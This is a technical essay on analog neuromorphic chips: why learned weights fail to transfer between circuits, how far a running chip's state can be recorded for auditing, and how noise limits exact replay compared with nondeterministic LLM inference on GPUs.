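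Software can make the same adjustment during training if it is given the chip's faults. *Hardware-conscious Software Training for Deep Neural Network Inference Accelerator Chips* (2026) includes the gain and offset of each amplifier in the calculations and tests the method on ten simulated chips. In *Advancing Memristive Analog Neuromorphic Networks*, Merrikh Bayat, Prezioso and colleagues (2016) used a similar method on a physical network of 428 memristors that recognised simple letter patterns. Weights calculated for perfect hardware gave 95% accuracy. When the team first located the chip's defects and included them in the training, accuracy rose to 100%. However, each chip then needs its own training run.

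Wunderlich and colleagues found direct evidence that learned weights adapt to individual circuits. For each neuron on their prototype, they measured the smallest weight that made it fire with a probability above 5%. Learning had pushed the weights for unrewarded actions below this value, so neurons that fired easily ended up with lower weights. These weights correlated with the neurons' firing thresholds, with a coefficient of 0.76.

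The corrections can also be stored outside the crossbar. *OpenMENA* (2025), which presents an open-source board for memristor experiments, describes writing the weights first and then training later parts of the network, such as the constants added to each output, to compensate for the writing errors. Copying only the crossbar would then reproduce the errors without the corrections.

Training does not always compensate for faults. In the network built by Merrikh Bayat and colleagues, learning on the chip reached only about 70% accuracy on a task with three letters, while imported weights reached 100%. *Unsupervised local learning based on voltage-dependent synaptic plasticity* (2025) reports a similar problem for a learning rule in which each synapse uses only local information. Accuracy fell from 82% to 56% when the voltage needed to change a titanium-oxide device varied by 20% between devices.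 In both cases, the devices differed in how they responded to the learning pulses. Training seems to compensate better for a neuron that is always too strong than for a device that doesn't change as the learning rule requires.

### The same bits on different circuits

Copying the 6-bit weights exactly from one BrainScaleS-2 chip to another may not reproduce the first chip's behaviour, because the analog circuits that use the weights differ from chip to chip.

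*Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* reports how much this matters for two networks that recognise handwritten digits. The Heidelberg team trained both networks in software, rounded their weights to 6 bits plus a sign, and ran the rounded networks in software and on a calibrated chip. They then continued training with the chip in the loop.

| Network | Software, 6-bit weights | Chip, same weights | Chip, after training in the loop |
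|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98.10% | 92.13% | 98.01% |
| Two dense layers | 97.36% | 92.46% | 96.30% |

With identical weights, the convolutional network made about four times as many mistakes on the chip as in software. The team attributed this to imperfect calibration and momentary noise. Only imperfect calibration reflects a lasting difference between circuits, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of noise. Training with the chip in the loop recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, even though the noise was still there. So either lasting differences caused most of the loss, or the training also made the network more tolerant of noise.

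The team then removed the calibration of synaptic strength and leakage. After one more pass through the training images, the dense network reached 96.07%, compared with 96.31% on the calibrated chip. Two chips with very different circuits could therefore perform almost equally well, but each would need its own weights.

Averaging can also hide differences between individual neurons. In *Event-based Backpropagation for Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, researchers gave 50 neuron circuits on BrainScaleS-2 the same single input and used the firing times to estimate how a change in the weight would affect them. The estimates differed from circuit to circuit, but their average agreed well with theory. A standard model may therefore describe the typical neuron accurately but be wrong about the neuron that made a particular decision.

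### Moving learned weights to other neurons

The digit experiments moved weights from ideal software to a real chip. Weights that have adapted to one chip could perform worse on another, as in the two-neuron example. Wunderlich and colleagues came close to testing this by moving learned weights to different neurons on the same chip.

Their prototype played a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to stay under a moving ball. The playing field has 32 columns, and each of the 32 neurons represents one. The paddle moves towards the column whose neuron fires most often. Perfect aim gives a reward of 1, each column of error reduces it by 0.3, and an error of more than three columns gives no reward. An agent that chooses at random averages about 0.1.

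After 50,000 rounds of learning, the team froze the weights and measured an average reward of 0.73. They then assigned the same weights to the neurons in 100 random arrangements, and the average reward fell to 0.37. The share of ball positions in which the paddle would catch the ball dropped from 85% to 47%. The copied weights still kept a little over 40% of the improvement over random play.

Another 50,000 rounds of learning, which take about 25 seconds, raised the average reward to 0.67. But the copied weights may have contributed little to this recovery, because in a separate test, uncalibrated neurons that started from random weights reached 0.65 in the same number of rounds. The copied weights may have sped up early learning, but these results don't measure that.

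Swapping neurons on one chip only approximates moving to another chip. It leaves out differences that affect a whole chip, which might make a real transfer harder. But the team had not calibrated the neurons individually for this test, and calibrated chips would probably lose less.

The same paper also tested whether hyperparameters optimised on one chip work on another. These are the settings under which learning takes place, including the neurons' voltages and time constants. The team optimised one set on each of three chips and tried all three sets on every chip, with 200 trials for each combination. The agent learned the game in all nine combinations, with small differences between chips, but in every trial it had to learn its weights on the chip being used. The result suggests that a replacement chip can learn with its predecessor's settings. The experiment did not test whether the replacement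 could use its predecessor's weights.

### The same weights on several chips

*The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) tests how well one set of weights works on different circuits by copying it from software into circuits with randomly chosen transistor mismatch. At a threshold mismatch of 1.3 millivolts, the network kept an accuracy of 93.3%. The median accuracy of ten circuits was 86.7% at 3 millivolts and 76.7% at 5 millivolts. The worst circuit reached 53%. Part of the loss arose because the output circuits had different gains, which favoured different classes on each chip. Retraining the four worst circuits from the copied weights raised their accuracy from 53–63% to 88–96%.

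Physical chips can behave much more alike if the design leaves less room for variation. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, built a small network that recognises which way an arrow points in an 8 by 8 pixel image. They trained it in software and built its weights into the chip as capacitors of fixed size, so the chip can't learn and every copy has the same weights, apart from manufacturing errors.

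The team tested five randomly chosen chips with 4,078 images, ten times each. The software network classified 98.65% of the images correctly, and the chips' average accuracies were between 0.84 and 2.18 percentage points lower. Known layout compromises shared by every chip caused 0.39 points of this loss. Across repeated tests of the same chip, the standard deviation of its accuracy was less than 0.14%, so most of the gap between the best and worst chips came from lasting differences between them.

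The five chips' accuracies were within 1.4 percentage points of one another, but only 90.3% of the images received the same label as in software in every run on every chip. The other 9.7%, about 400 images, received a different label from the software's at least once. If an investigator used a spare chip to check a disputed decision about one of these images, the chips' similar accuracy would be little help.

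Raghav and colleagues could partly predict which images were at risk. Each neuron compares two voltages and outputs 1 or 0, depending on which is higher. The voltage differences on the chips deviated from the simulated values by about 18 millivolts on average. In 89% of the cases where a neuron gave the wrong output, the simulated difference was below 30 millivolts. An investigator with a good circuit model could therefore estimate whether a particular decision was close enough for another chip to reverse it.

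### Training for any chip instead of one chip

To use the same weights on many chips, designers can train the network to tolerate typical faults without adapting it to any particular set of them. Drolet and colleagues did this for ReRAM crossbars that have no transistor at each device, so writing one device can disturb others. They measured these disturbances on 144 devices from three crossbars and found conductance changes of up to 60 µS, in a working range of 100 to 400 µS. The devices written first changed most because they were exposed to every later write.

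During training, the software added errors, drawn at random from the measurements, to the weights for every batch of examples. It also replaced some weights with the values of stuck devices. Because the pattern of faults changed with each batch, the network could not learn to depend on any one pattern.

The team then simulated 10,000 transfers to crossbars on a simple task with two classes of points. With ordinary training, only 18.5% of the test points were labeled correctly in at least 95% of transfers. The new method raised this share to 79.5%, but about a fifth of the points still fell short. For an investigator, this share is more useful than average accuracy because it measures how reliably individual decisions survive a transfer.

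*Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that models trained with a mixture of digital and memristor hardware kept most of their accuracy after transfer to another memristor chip, while models trained in software at full precision lost a lot. VGG-8, an image-recognition network trained on the mixed hardware, lost less than 2%.

This seems to contradict the Pong experiment, in which weights learned on a chip did badly on other neurons. One explanation is that the two networks were trained with different kinds of error. The neurons on the BrainScaleS-2 prototype had the same faults in every round, so learning could adapt to them. Memristor writing errors are partly random, so a network trained with them has to work despite a range of errors, and the writing errors on another chip are similar. The loss described in the memristor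 paper comes from writing errors, and faulty neurons or amplifiers might cause a larger loss.

A direct test of copying would train a network on one physical chip, load the same weights into a second, and compare the two chips' decisions on individual inputs. None of these experiments does all three. The Pong test used only one chip, the capacitive chips involved no learning, and the memristor paper compares accuracies rather than decisions on individual inputs.

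### Hinton's argument for mortal computation

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton argued that engineers might deliberately accept that the weights learned by a piece of hardware are "only useful for that specific hardware instance" (quoted in Kleiner, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). He called this mortal computation because when the hardware fails, what it has learned is lost.

Hinton argues that making machines behave alike, so that they can all run the same program, takes energy and precise manufacturing. If each chip instead learned to use its own circuits, including their unknown irregularities, designers could use cheaper hardware that needs less power, but they would lose the ability to copy the weights from one chip to another.

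Geoffrey Hinton made the argument for mortal networks, whose learned weights work only on their own hardware, in his paper on the Forward-Forward algorithm. The algorithm trains a network one layer at a time. Backpropagation needs an accurate model of what each layer did, and Ulmann and colleagues note that mismatched analog devices cause errors in the gradients it calculates. Forward-Forward doesn't need such a model because it has no backward pass. Renaudineau and colleagues ran two other methods without a backward pass on ReRAM arrays. A network trained with one of them remained highly accurate for two months, so a mortal network can last for some time if its hardware does.

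In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) develop the energy argument, writing that moving data between a processor and separate memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic. This is a good reason to build in-memory chips, but not necessarily mortal ones. HERMES also avoids this data movement, yet engineers can copy its weights from a file to any number of chips. The case for mortal chips therefore depends on the further energy savings from tolerating irregular circuits, which none of the transfer experiments measures.

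It is also unclear how fundamental the obstacle to copying is. Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's "mortal computation". It could be an ordinary computation that an outside programmer doesn't fully know, or the hardware could be doing something beyond the standard mathematical model of a computer. The experiments fit the first reading. Once Merrikh Bayat and colleagues had located their chip's defects, software could calculate weights that worked perfectly on it. The Pong weights failed on other neurons because nobody had adjusted them to those neurons, and there is no sign that adjusting them would have been impossible.

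### Copying behaviour through distillation

Hinton proposed distillation as a way to pass on what a mortal network has learned. A second network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of the first, the teacher. The student can have different weights and even a different structure, so it doesn't matter that the teacher's weights are useless on the new hardware.

The student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its final answers. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a network shown a picture of a dog assigns a probability of 0.9 to "dog", 0.06 to "wolf", 0.02 to "fox" and only 0.0001 to "cat". The student can learn from the smaller probabilities which animals the teacher treats as similar, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone.

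Engineers often make these small probabilities easier to learn from by raising a parameter called the temperature, T. If the network's raw score for class i is z_i, the softened probability is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Suppose there are three classes, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 at T = 1. At T = 2 they become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The order is the same, but the two less likely classes now have more influence on the student's training.

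Lyu et al. (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, point out that distillation can copy a model's function without revealing its internal parameters. They treat this as a theft risk, but it would also make distillation useful to the owner of an analog chip whose individual weights cannot be read.

How well distillation works depends on what the chip outputs. The arrow-recognition chip has four one-bit outputs, so a student network would learn little more than the labels. If a chip outputs detailed scores, they include the effects of its faults. For example, if one output has too much gain, the student will learn the exaggerated scores. This is a problem only if the aim is to recover the network the chip's designers intended, rather than to copy this chip's behaviour.

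A student that gives the same answers may also arrive at them differently. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) compares the internal workings of language models, including GPT-2 and its distilled version DistilGPT2. The students generally preserved the teachers' broad behaviour but reorganised, compressed or discarded internal components. They often relied on fewer critical components, which made them less robust to damage and to unfamiliar inputs. An investigator who studies the student to learn why the original chip made a mistake could therefore find a different cause, or find that the student doesn't make the mistake.

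### Is copying just an engineering problem?

The main objection to Hinton's argument is that copying an analog chip is hard but possible. Engineers could add connections that read the signals between some of the layers, which would take little extra space and energy. They could then distil the network one group of layers at a time, which is easier than learning everything from the final outputs. They could also send test inputs through each group and calculate its effective weights. Once they had a good digital copy, they could use it to program any number of other chips, so they would have to do the difficult work of making that copy only once.

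Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle on research chips. On the BrainScaleS-2 version used for the digit tests, one full multiplication took 5 milliseconds because of a design fault unrelated to copying. Even at that rate, running 2,048 test inputs, the number Le Gallo and colleagues used for each HERMES crossbar, would take only about ten seconds.

The experiments support Hinton's narrower claim that copying the weights alone can fail badly. In the Pong test, the copy lost more than half of the improvement over chance. But the experiments also support the objection, because accuracy recovered in most cases once engineers measured the new chip's faults or trained the network on it. They don't yet show that a copy would make the same individual decisions. The chips that Raghav and colleagues tested had the same weights and similar accuracy, but still treated some images differently.

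Retraining also requires data or a task to train on. The Pong agent could play the same game again, and the digit network still had its training images. A chip that had adapted to two years of factory sensor data could be reproduced this way only if someone had recorded the data. Without that record, its owner would have to distil the network or measure its effective weights, and both methods require the original chip to be working. The owner would therefore have to copy the chip before it fails, and copy it again as it continues to learn.

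## How much of a running chip can be recorded

An owner who wants to copy a learning chip before it fails, or record what it did, depends on the converters and output lines built into it, which are far fewer than its devices. Having so few is a small problem for stored weights that stay fixed while they are read row by row, but a much larger one for voltages that last a few microseconds and for weights that change during the reading.

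### Why a crossbar reports sums

Each column wire in a crossbar adds the outputs of its devices, so a column of 256 devices needs only one conversion, which saves energy. If every device had its own converter, the chip would need 256 conversions for the same result, plus digital circuits to add them up. The chip would also consist mostly of converters, because a converter needs many transistors, while a memristor takes up little more space than the crossing of two wires.

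*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes how, when BrainScaleS-2 multiplies, one 8-bit converter measures the combined charge from all the synapses in a column. In this mode a column has 128 weights of 6 bits each, or 768 bits in all. One result contains at most 8 bits, so working out the weights from the results alone would take at least 96 results. This isn't necessary on BrainScaleS-2, because the weights are digital and the chip has a separate way to read them, but a memristor array can usually be read only through its columns.

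BrainScaleS-2 has room for a converter for every column because it uses a compact type, which *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) identifies as single-slope. A single-slope converter raises a reference voltage steadily while a counter runs, and outputs the count at which the reference passes the column's voltage. This is slow, because 8 bits take up to 256 counts and each additional bit doubles the time. At an assumed 256 million counts per second, an 8-bit conversion takes up to 1 microsecond and a 12-bit conversion up to 16.

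Connections that lead off the chip are scarce too. BrainScaleS-1, the predecessor of BrainScaleS-2, is an uncut silicon wafer with 384 chips and about 43 million synapses. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (Schmidt, Montes and colleagues, 2023) reports 11,904 contacts between the wafer and its circuit board, or about one for every 3,600 synapses. These contacts also have to carry power and digital signals.

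### Stored weights can wait

Suppose an array has 256 rows, 256 columns and one converter per column, and each reading takes 1 microsecond, slightly longer than a single-cell reading on HERMES. With one row switched on at a time, each reading covers the 256 cells in that row, so a pass over the array takes 256 microseconds. If an auditor reads each cell 100 times to reduce noise, reading the whole array takes 26 milliseconds, and with 10,000 readings per cell it takes 2.6 seconds.

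HERMES has 64 arrays and four devices per weight. Even if the auditor went through the arrays and devices one after another, reading every device 100 times would take less than 7 seconds, and reading every device 10,000 times would take about 11 minutes. Mythic's Vanguard has roughly 7,300 cells per converter, so reading each cell 100 times would take 0.7 seconds under the same assumption.

Having few converters slows the reading of an idle chip but loses no information. The estimate assumes that the chip lets an auditor switch on single rows and see the raw counts. Reading can also disturb some devices slightly, which is another drawback of taking many readings.

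Digital weights are even easier to record. On BrainScaleS-2 they fit into less than 100 kilobytes. *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (Müller, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) gives 41 mebibytes for a whole BrainScaleS-1 wafer, including the filters that determine which signals each synapse responds to. Schmidt and colleagues' memory test writes and reads every cell on the wafer at least ten times in about ten minutes, so reading every cell once should take a minute or less.

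### State that lasts microseconds

A recorder that samples the membrane voltages of 512 neurons a million times a second, with 8 bits per sample, produces

512 × 1,000,000 × 8 ≈ 4.1 billion bits per second

or 31 gigabytes a minute. This covers only one quantity per neuron. The neuron circuits on BrainScaleS-2 also have an adaptation current, which changes how readily a neuron fires depending on its recent activity. The synapses add two timing measurements each, or 262,144 values in all, although these build up over many pulses and need less frequent sampling.

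The necessary sampling rate depends on how fast the voltages change, and both BrainScaleS systems run much faster than biology. A biological membrane typically takes about 10 milliseconds to return most of the way to its resting voltage. The table shows what is required to sample 512 neurons ten times in that period.

| Speed relative to biology | Membrane time constant | Samples per second and neuron | Data rate at 8 bits |
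|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real time) | 10 ms | 1,000 | 4.1 Mbit/s |
| 1,000 (BrainScaleS-2) | 10 µs | 1 million | 4.1 Gbit/s |
| 10,000 (BrainScaleS-1) | 1 µs | 10 million | 41 Gbit/s |

One second of emulated time produces the same 4.1 megabits in every row. A faster chip therefore needs the same amount of storage for the same episode but has to send the data there faster.

Spikes, the brief digital signals that neurons send each other, run into the same limit, because the rate of communication rises in proportion to the acceleration, as *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* notes. A full BrainScaleS-1 wafer has up to 196,608 neurons. If each fires 100 times per emulated second, the wafer produces about 200 billion spikes per real second. With 32 bits for the address and time of each spike, this comes to 6.3 terabits per second, about 130 times what the wafer's 48 one-gigabit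 network links can carry. Müller and colleagues put the spike rate higher, at over a trillion per second.

Memory close to the wafer allows short recordings. Each link belongs to a programmable chip, an FPGA, with 1.25 gibibytes of memory. If the wafer could pass on every spike, the 48 memories together would be full after about 80 milliseconds, or nearly 14 minutes of emulated time. That is enough for many experiments but not for continuous monitoring.

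### What three chips can record

The membrane voltage is the only analog property of a BrainScaleS-1 neuron that can be recorded directly. Each neuron has an amplifier that can connect it to one of its chip's two analog outputs. Groups of eight chips share these outputs, so the whole wafer has 96. The external equipment that Schmidt and colleagues describe has 12 converters that each read one of eight outputs at a time, so it records 12 neurons at once, or one in 16,384. They had developed a replacement with 96 channels, which would raise the share to one in 2,048.

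Everything else about a neuron has to be inferred from its voltage. To find the refractory period, the pause after a spike during which a neuron cannot fire again, the team made the neuron fire continuously and measured the time between spikes. Measuring synapse strength from voltage traces for every neuron circuit would have taken too long, because only 12 traces could be recorded at a time. The team therefore measured a sample and applied the average to the whole wafer, which made the differences between neurons the largest source of error.

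BrainScaleS-2 is much easier to observe. *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity* (Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2022) describes two converter channels for each of the chip's 512 columns. An on-chip processor can sample the membrane voltages of all the neurons in a tight loop and write them to memory on or off the chip. A separate converter records single neurons with better resolution in time and voltage (*A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware*, 2022). The on-chip processors have no direct access to this converter's data or to the spikes (*Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware*, 2024), so a learning program running on them cannot simply save either along with the weights.

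HERMES, by contrast, has no analog neurons. Between multiplications, its only analog state is the conductances, and digital circuits hold the rest. Recording every converter output, along with the inputs and digital settings, would therefore be enough to calculate all the later digital steps. But the chip has 16,384 converters. If each produced one 8-bit result per microsecond, the recording would require 131 gigabits per second, 32 times the rate for the voltages of 512 neurons in the earlier example.

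### Smeared snapshots

A copy of a learning chip's weights can describe a state the chip was never in, because the weights can change while they are being read. For example, a network might add two weights, 0.7 and 0.3, and always output 1. An auditor reads the first weight as 0.7. Learning then shifts the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the auditor reads the second as 0.4. The copied weights add up to 1.1, although the chip's weights added up to 1 before and after the change.

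A simple estimate shows how common this is. If learning changes each weight at random moments, r times per second on average, and reading the array takes T seconds, then the share of weights that change between the start of the reading and their own turn is

1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

For the array of 256 by 256 cells, with 1 microsecond per reading and ten updates per weight and second, this gives:

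| Readings per cell | Time for the array | Weights changed before their turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.256 ms | 0.13% |
| 100 | 25.6 ms | 12% |
| 10,000 | 2.56 s | 96% |

Averaging makes each value more precise but spreads the values over a longer period. If a single reading has independent noise σ, each update moves a weight by a random amount of typical size s, and the array has R rows that take t seconds per reading, then N readings per cell leave an average squared error of about

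σ²/N + s² r R t N/2

relative to the weights at the start. The error is smallest at N = (σ/s) √(2/(R r t)). With σ and s both 1% of the weight range, the best choice in this example is 28 readings, and the remaining error is about 0.27%. On a chip that is not learning, 10,000 readings would reduce the same noise to 0.01%.

The order of the readings also matters. If an auditor reads each row 28 times before moving on, the first row is measured 7 milliseconds before the last. If the auditor instead reads the whole array 28 times, the average for every weight covers the same 7 milliseconds, to within a quarter of a millisecond. Changes during that time still blur the values, but in the same way for every row.

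The timing measurements in the synapses of BrainScaleS-2 can have the same problem, because the converters digitise them one row at a time. If each row takes 1 microsecond, reading 256 rows takes about a quarter of a second in emulated time. A neuron that fires 20 times per emulated second would fire about five times during that readout.

### Pausing, selecting and copying

Pausing learning during a readout keeps it from changing the stored weights before all of them have been read. On BrainScaleS-2 this disrupts little, because the processors that calculate the updates can also read the weights, so a program could copy them between two updates. On a memristor array, careful reading takes longer and occupies rows and columns that the chip needs to operate. A camera that stopped for 2.6 seconds would miss whatever happened in front of it and could not learn from it.

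Membrane voltages cannot be held for a slow reading, because the neurons have no clock to stop and their voltages decay within microseconds. On BrainScaleS-1, the alternative is to end the run, evaluate it and start another. *Accelerated Physical Emulation of Bayesian Inference in Spiking Neural Networks* (Kungl, Schmitt and colleagues, 2019) describes small networks trained this way in 500 rounds of 10 milliseconds each. The networks ran for 5 seconds in total, but the training took about 500 seconds, because every round also involved configuration, data transfer and calculations on an ordinary computer. Much of this overhead came from the software that set up each run, so better software could reduce it.

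Engineers can also record only some of the neurons. For a layered network, Müller and colleagues suggest recording the input and output layers. This captures the network's output but omits the layers in between, where an investigator would look for the reason behind it. Recording different neurons in each repeated run would fill the gap only if the runs were alike. With 12 channels, covering a full BrainScaleS-1 wafer would take 16,384 runs.

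Recording spikes instead of voltages reduces the data by an amount that depends on how active the neurons are. If each of the 512 neurons of BrainScaleS-2 spiked 5 times per emulated second, they would produce 82 megabits per second, or 2% of the rate for voltages. At 100 spikes each, they would produce 1.6 gigabits per second, or 40%. In the networks that Kungl and colleagues built, each neuron represents a yes-or-no variable that counts as "yes" during the neuron's refractory period, so the spike times and the length of that period are enough to give the complete state of the variables.

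Other questions can't be answered from a neuron's spikes alone. If a neuron should have responded to a pedestrian but stayed silent, its spike record is the same whether its voltage came within a millivolt of the threshold or never moved. An engineer who has all the incoming spikes, the weights and a good model of the neuron can estimate the voltage. The starting voltage hardly matters, because less than 1% of its influence remains after five time constants. But any error in the model carries over into the estimate, and a small error is enough to hide a near miss.

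Designers could also add shadow registers, extra memory cells that copy many values at once and hold them to be read out slowly. For the digital weights of BrainScaleS-2, this would double the weight memory. Conductances are analog, so the chip would have to digitize them all simultaneously, which would require a converter for every device. A digital record of the requested weights would not need these converters, but it would leave out the write errors.

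### Are such chips only partly observable?

Abreu and Pedersen (2024), in *Neuromorphic Programming*, argue that limited access to the state is one of five basic differences between neuromorphic and conventional computers. Ordinary programming assumes that programmers can inspect the machine's state. On neuromorphic hardware, especially hardware with analog components, "the system state can only be read out in parts", which they call a key difficulty for computations that change over time. An engineer can read the remaining parts later if the chip's weights are fixed, but on a learning chip those parts may have changed by then.

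One of Abreu and Pedersen's examples is reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a network's internal connections untrained and train only a final layer that interprets its activity. Training that layer requires a record of the activity, which some devices may be unable to provide. To address this, they recommend computations in which each part uses only the information available to it locally. This helps programmers but could make auditing harder, because designers have less reason to include the converters that would make a chip's state visible if the chip can learn without collecting that state in one place.

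Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of how much is hidden on particular chips. The two BrainScaleS generations support it, but they also show that how much can be recorded depends on a chip's design. The Heidelberg group's first generation could record 12 neurons per wafer. The second has converters for every column, and Pehle and colleagues write that these have access to "all relevant analog states". Bandwidth and timing still limit how much anyone can record at once.

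A quantity that nobody can measure directly may also follow from one that they can. Control engineers call a system observable if its outputs over time are enough to determine its internal state. In a simple neuron model, the membrane voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + I/g

where τ is the membrane time constant, E the resting voltage, g the leak conductance and I the current from the synapses. Someone who records V closely enough can therefore calculate I from the voltage and its rate of change.

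However, the calculation magnifies noise. Suppose τ is 10 microseconds, the samples are 1 microsecond apart, and each has an independent error of 1 millivolt. The difference between two samples then has an error of 1.4 millivolts, and multiplying the rate of change by τ turns this into 14 millivolts. Averaging over more samples reduces the error but blurs rapid changes in the current. The calculation also gives only the total current into the neuron, not which of the 256 synapses supplied it.

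## Running the same inputs twice

If an engineer records all of an analog chip's inputs and runs them through the chip again with its weights unchanged, the outputs will usually differ a little from the first run, because the noise in the chip's devices and circuits is different each time. This difference, called trial-to-trial variation, rules out exact replay on most analog chips. Whether it also changes the chip's decisions depends on how close those decisions were.

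### The digital baseline

Digital computers don't always repeat their results either. They round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, because rounding removes each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101.

On the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large language models, the order in which numbers are added often depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a language model received the same request 1,000 times and always chose the most probable next token, or piece of text. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. Then 992 answers gave a physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York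 City". The full answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions.

A single matrix multiplication gives identical bits however often it runs on the same data, so the GPU itself was not behaving randomly. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) likewise describes a truly unpredictable order of additions as uncommon when language models run. Engineers can therefore make the answers repeat exactly by keeping that order the same however many requests there are. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slows the computation. A test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, and *CoRun* (2026) measured longer delays for every type of operation it examined.

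Fixing the order for different batch sizes doesn't cover everything a server does. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if the same model, settings, prompt and sampling state always produce bit-for-bit identical scores for the next token. They tested the deterministic modes of two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, in four configurations. Three of the four passed every comparison with one model, but all four produced mismatches with another, for example when the server processed a prompt in pieces or reused stored results from an earlier request. Qin and colleagues then built a program that fixes its arithmetic in advance, and formally verified its design. The program matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

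Exact digital replay is possible, with some loss of speed, as long as the model, software and type of device stay the same, a condition stated in *DiFR* (2025). Fully digital neuromorphic chips also allow it. One of them, TrueNorth, has an exact software model, as Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017) note in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*.

An analog crossbar adds all the currents in a column at once, so there is no order of additions to hold constant. Runs differ because charges move and defects fluctuate, and nobody can return them to their earlier positions. On a chip such as HERMES, an engineer could recalculate the digital steps from recorded converter outputs, but that would replay the old run without testing what the analog part does with the same inputs.

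### From a noisy current to a different decision

A strict test of replay requires every converter to give the same number both times, and a chip can fail it even with very little noise. Suppose the noise in each column has a standard deviation of a tenth of a converter step, and the true currents lie at random positions within their steps. Two readings of the same column then differ about 11% of the time. If the noise is independent between columns, two runs of the same multiplication on a crossbar with 256 columns will almost never match in every column. Even with noise of a thousandth of a step, they would fail to match about one time in four.

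Many of these differences have no effect on the final decision. Suppose a chip gives a score of 5.2 to "pedestrian" and 5.0 to "no pedestrian" on average, and chooses the higher one. The winning margin, m, is 0.2. If each score has independent noise of 0.07, the noise on the margin has a standard deviation s of √2 × 0.07, or about 0.1. The decision flips when the noise lowers the margin by more than m. For normally distributed noise, the probability is

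P(flip) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here m is 2s, so about 2.3% of runs give the less usual answer. With average scores of 5.05 and 5.00, the share would be 31%. The same formula applies to a single threshold, with m as the distance between the average signal and the threshold.

| Margin | Runs with the less usual decision | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
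| 0.5s | 31% | 43% |
| 1s | 16% | 27% |
| 2s | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3s | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| 4s | 0.003% | 0.006% |

The last column is the relevant one for an engineer who doesn't know whether the original run gave the usual answer.

The formula uses the margin averaged over many runs, but a recorded margin includes the noise of a single run. If the engineer knows nothing else about the average, the difference between the recorded margin and the next one has a standard deviation of √2 s. A recorded margin of 2s then gives a 7.9% chance that the replay will flip the decision, compared with 2.3% for an average margin of 2s.

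The formula can also be badly wrong if the noise isn't normally distributed. Suppose a defect in one ReRAM device holds an electron 1% of the time and lowers the margin by 1 unit while it does. The standard deviation of this noise is about 0.1 units. If the margin is otherwise 0.9 units, or about nine standard deviations, the formula predicts that the decision will practically never flip, but it will flip 1% of the time.

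Averaging can make decisions more repeatable. If the chip runs each input 16 times and decides on the average score, independent noise falls to a quarter, and a margin of 0.5s becomes one of 2s. This takes 16 times as many analog operations and does little to reduce the slow part of 1/f noise.

The capacitive chips' accuracy stayed nearly constant in repeated tests, but many individual decisions could still have flipped between runs. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 test images have margins of 0.5s and the chip usually gets each one right. In each run it will get about 31 of them wrong, give or take five, so its accuracy will vary by only about half a percentage point, even though it gets a different set of images wrong each time.

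### When outputs affect the next inputs

A chip that steers a robot influences what the robot's camera sees next, so one different decision can change all the inputs that follow. This problem doesn't arise when a chip sorts separate photographs, because it can get one wrong without affecting the next.

If a robot makes 1,000 decisions and each has an independent 0.1% chance of flipping, the chance that a replay repeats all of them is

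0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

For a 99% chance of repeating the whole sequence, each decision would need a flip probability of about 0.001%, and so a margin of about 4.3s. In practice, the risk is unlikely to be spread so evenly. If two decisions were exact ties and the other 998 were safe, the expected number of flips would still be one, but the whole sequence would repeat only 25% of the time. An engineer could use recorded margins to find the decisions most likely to flip.

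The language-model experiment is a digital example of the same process. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the eight answers that diverged at token 103 continued from a different text. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how small rounding differences pass through a model's layers and from one step to the next until they change the output. The most common text appeared in only 78 of the 1,000 answers.

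An engineer can avoid this divergence by supplying the recorded inputs at every step, whatever the chip outputs during the replay. If each decision has a 0.1% chance of differing, about one of the 1,000 decisions will differ on average, and the engineer can still compare the others with the record. This tests only the chip's response to each recorded situation. To find out what would have happened after a different decision, the engineer has to let the robot, or a simulation of it, respond to the new outputs.

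Only some flips lead to a lasting difference. If the robot is following a line on the floor and briefly steers left instead of right, its next camera images will show the error, and it will probably return to the line. At a fork, the same brief steering error could send it down another path.

### Measured variation on two BrainScaleS systems

In *DelGrad*, Göltz, Weber and colleagues (2024) measured how much trial-to-trial variation contributes to the errors of trained networks on BrainScaleS-2. Each network classified points by which of three regions of a yin-yang figure they fell in. A point's coordinates were encoded as spike times and passed through 30 hidden neurons to three output neurons, one per region, and the first output neuron to fire determined the classification. Some networks learned only weights, while others also learned axonal delays, which set how long each neuron's spikes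 take to reach the next layer.

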